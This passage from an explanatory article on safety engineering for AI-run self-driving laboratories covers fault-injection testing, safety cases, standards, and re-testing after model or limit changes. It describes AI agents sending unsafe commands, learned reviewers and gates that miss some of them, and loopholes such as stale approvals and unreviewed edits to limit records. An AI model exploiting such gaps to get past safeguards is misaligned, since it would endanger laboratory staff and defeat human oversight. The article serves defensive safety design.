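If the engineer runs these tests only with every safeguard switched on, the first safeguard may stop each fault and leave the others untested. The tests are therefore worth repeating with one safeguard disabled at a time. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* restricts tests without the software gate to simulation or to a risk-assessed hardware-in-the-loop setup with the physical interlocks active.

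Its proposed tests give four separate safety results: how often the system breaks a safety limit, what share of dangerous actions it intercepts, how many normal actions it blocks, and how long it takes to reach a safe state after a failure. A single score could hide a serious weakness. For example, a bench could do very well on the first three measures but take ten minutes to cut the heater. The listed faults include slipping grippers, displaced labware, communication timeouts and overheating. The plan has not yet produced evidence from systematic safety tests on hardware.

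The Toronto campaign left similar gaps. Liu and colleagues note that they never used the emergency stop or the ordinary stop control during the campaign. They also haven't tested a run in which a predefined bad condition pauses the agent, calls a person, and then resumes or aborts on that person's decision. A laboratory could test all three in an afternoon with blank samples and find any broken stop button before an emergency.

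A test with a simulated heater doesn't reveal how slowly the real thermocouple responds or how much heat the metal keeps releasing after the power is off, so the last test should use the real heater and a vessel of water. The engineer disables the gate, requests 95 °C, notes when the contactor opens, and records the highest temperature. If the water peaks at 86 °C, a trip limit of 81 °C is too high for a solvent that boils at 82 °C.

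CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend a similar progression for industrial plants. Operators start with quick, rough tests on equipment meant for testing, move on to realistic systems with hardware in the loop, and only then connect the AI to the live plant.

### The safety case

A safety case combines this evidence into a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. It usually consists of claims, the evidence for them, and arguments for why the evidence is sufficient. Anderson and Dennis wrote one for their hypothetical robot in a spent-fuel pond, with comments from the UK's nuclear regulator and the operator of the Sellafield site.

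The top claim is that the robot is adequately safe. The claims below it are that the designers compared the alternatives, found the hazards, derived safety requirements from them and met those requirements, and that the site will manage the robot properly in use. In the UK nuclear industry, the designers must also show that they controlled the development process well, and someone independent must check the final software and its tests.

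The safety case describes two ways to keep the robot from hitting the pond or its contents. The first is the ring of whiskers that cuts power to the propellers on contact. The second uses a learned image classifier and a separate ultrasonic or laser sensor to detect obstacles. If either detects one, a rule-based controller steers the robot away, which is gentler than a dead stop. The safety claim depends on the ultrasonic or laser sensor and on the controller, whose rules a model checker can explore. It doesn't depend on the classifier, because the other sensor should still detect a wall that the classifier misses.

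In 2023, Anderson and Dennis were reasonably certain that the whiskers could already be used, but the second design needed verification tools that existed only as academic software. Several parts of the safety case are placeholders because the robot is hypothetical. The case shows how such an argument could be built, not that a regulator has accepted one. Still, a laboratory could sensibly treat a learned safeguard the same way, installing the model for whatever it catches and making sure that the safety argument holds without it.

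For the reactor bench, the top claim might be that the vessel will overheat less than once in 1,000 years. If the design has a two-channel trip and the analysis takes no credit for the reviewer, the top claim depends on claims like these.

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The trip fails in at most 0.05% of demands | Failure data, yearly proof tests, sensors in different parts of the vessel | Someone sets both limits from the same wrong record |
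| The gate misses at most 10% of unsafe commands when its records are right | All 128 combinations checked, and 29 representative commands without a miss | A second route to the heater that avoids the gate |
| A stale record explains at most 5% of unsafe commands | An investigation of each one | Too few cases to tell |
| The agent sends at most five unsafe commands a year | Logs of refusals and trips | A new model or a new kind of experiment |

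The third claim is the weakest. Even with no stale records, the laboratory would need 59 unsafe commands to support a share below 5%, which would take about 12 years. A better approach is to assume a higher share and check whether the top claim still holds. With a gate that misses 10%, raising the share from 5% to 10% increases the accident rate from about 0.0004 to 0.0005 a year, so this design can tolerate the uncertainty, although it couldn't with a single-channel trip.

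### Standards in late 2026

No standard yet specifies how to certify a language model as a safeguard. The main published document is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from January 2024 that BSI's catalogue lists as current. It gives guidance but sets no requirements that a product could be tested against.

Its most useful idea for a laboratory is to classify AI by how it is used. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) summarises the scheme, which has six levels. At A1, the AI makes automated decisions within the safety system. At D, the AI is outside the safety function and can't affect it, because the designers have separated the two and constrained what the AI can do. Ordinary risk-reduction methods are enough at level D.

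An agent that can't change, reset or bypass the trip comes close to level D. Its behavior still determines how often the trip has to act, so the calculation should include its demand rate. An agent that could lift the trip would be at the other end of the scale.

ISO/IEC TS 22440, now in preparation, will succeed the technical report and set actual requirements. According to DIN's project page for *Artificial intelligence – Functional safety and AI systems*, the first part will cover the uses of AI that the technical report discusses. It is meant for use alongside existing functional safety standards. In October, the hydrogen paper still described the specification as a committee draft.

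European law is further along, but it mostly concerns manufacturers. The EU Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the Omnibus moves the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery from the EU's AI Act to the Machinery Regulation, so that manufacturers don't need two separate assessments. The European Commission still has to write those requirements. *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), from Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy, gives 2 August 2028 as the date from which they must apply. Until harmonised AI standards exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers may use those made under the AI Act.

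AI in a machine counts as high-risk only if the machine belongs to a category subject to outside assessment and the AI either is a safety component or could endanger people or property if it failed. Functions that only improve performance or convenience don't count. The UK government expects relatively few machines to qualify at present. According to a European Parliament summary, safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning are one category that always needs an outside assessor. This category could include a camera system that keeps learning when to stop a robot arm for a person. It is less clear whether it includes a model that stays fixed until its supplier replaces it.

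An agent that picks reaction temperatures would probably not count as a safety component. The Machinery Regulation also excludes machinery specially designed and built for research and temporary use in a laboratory. This exclusion may cover many home-made self-driving laboratories. Their safety case would then have to satisfy the university's safety office and the workplace regulator instead.

### After something changes

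Test results describe the bench only as it was when tested. Small changes to limits, records or models can make those results out of date, even if nobody changes the safeguard itself.

For example, the ion-trap filter's stored approvals can remain in effect after the limits change. Wang and colleagues have the operator cancel the affected approvals by hand because the filter can't identify them. They decided against re-simulating every script after each change because this would be too slow during routine tuning.

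Suppose a script that heats to 75 °C has a stored approval, and a chemist then lowers the limit to 65 °C for a more volatile solvent. If the agent resubmits the script, the filter passes it. This may be easy to fix. The simulated list of operations depends on the script and the simulated devices, not on the limits, so the filter could store that list with each approval and quickly check the old values against the new limits without rerunning the simulation.

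In Toronto, the limit changed outside the approval process. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked the agent to measure every well and raised the budget from 20 to 30 injections. Liu and colleagues report that the interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went straight into the campaign's record. It did no harm, and the campaign used exactly 20 injections. But the gate enforces whatever the record contains, so anyone or anything able to write to the record can change the limit without a review. A gate that accepted only limits with a valid signature would prevent this. The laboratory would also need a quick way to sign amendments, or people will keep editing the record.

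Model updates are harder to handle because nobody can inspect a model and see what has changed. GPT-5.5, for instance, did far worse than its predecessor on the BEAKER benchmark's safety questions. An update can also change how often the agent sends unsafe commands, which kinds it sends, and how much its mistakes overlap with the reviewer's. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that even an unchanged model can become less accurate if the plant begins to produce data unlike its training data. They advise operators to set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional control.

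To notice such changes, a laboratory has to know what it was running. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* proposes that each run have a manifest listing the versions of the software and the model, the devices, their calibration and the injected faults, and it treats a missing entry as a failure. If the model runs on a company's servers, the laboratory can record only the version name the company provides. Repeating a fixed set of test commands every week would help to detect a change in the model when its version name stays the same.

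Not every change requires a full repeat.

| Change | Tests to repeat | Evidence that still holds |
|---|---|---|
| New model for the agent | The rate and kinds of unsafe commands, and the reviewer's misses on them | Gate logic and trip reliability |
| New model for the reviewer | Its misses and false alarms | Gate logic and trip reliability |
| New solvent or reaction | Hazard analysis, limits, the water test at the new trip setting | Gate logic and the failure data for the trip's parts |
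| New limit in the gate | Edge values and stored approvals | Trip reliability |
| New heater, pump or connection | Hazard analysis and fault injection on the whole bench | Tests of parts that the new device can't affect |

The first two rows show a practical reason to rely on fixed safeguards. If the safety case includes no risk reduction from the reviewer, replacing the reviewer doesn't change the calculated risk. If the case depended on the reviewer missing fewer than 1% of hazards, each update to the reviewer would require another 299 trials.

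A new agent still affects the calculation through the number of unsafe commands it issues. After an update, a laboratory needs about seven months without an unsafe command to be 95% confident that the rate is below five a year, and the supplier may well have released another model by then. Replaying old work is faster, as in the Toronto team's simulated campaigns, which kept the real analysis tools and submission checks. A laboratory could run each new model through its old campaigns, add the faults from its hazard analysis, and count the unsafe commands before giving the model access to a real heater.
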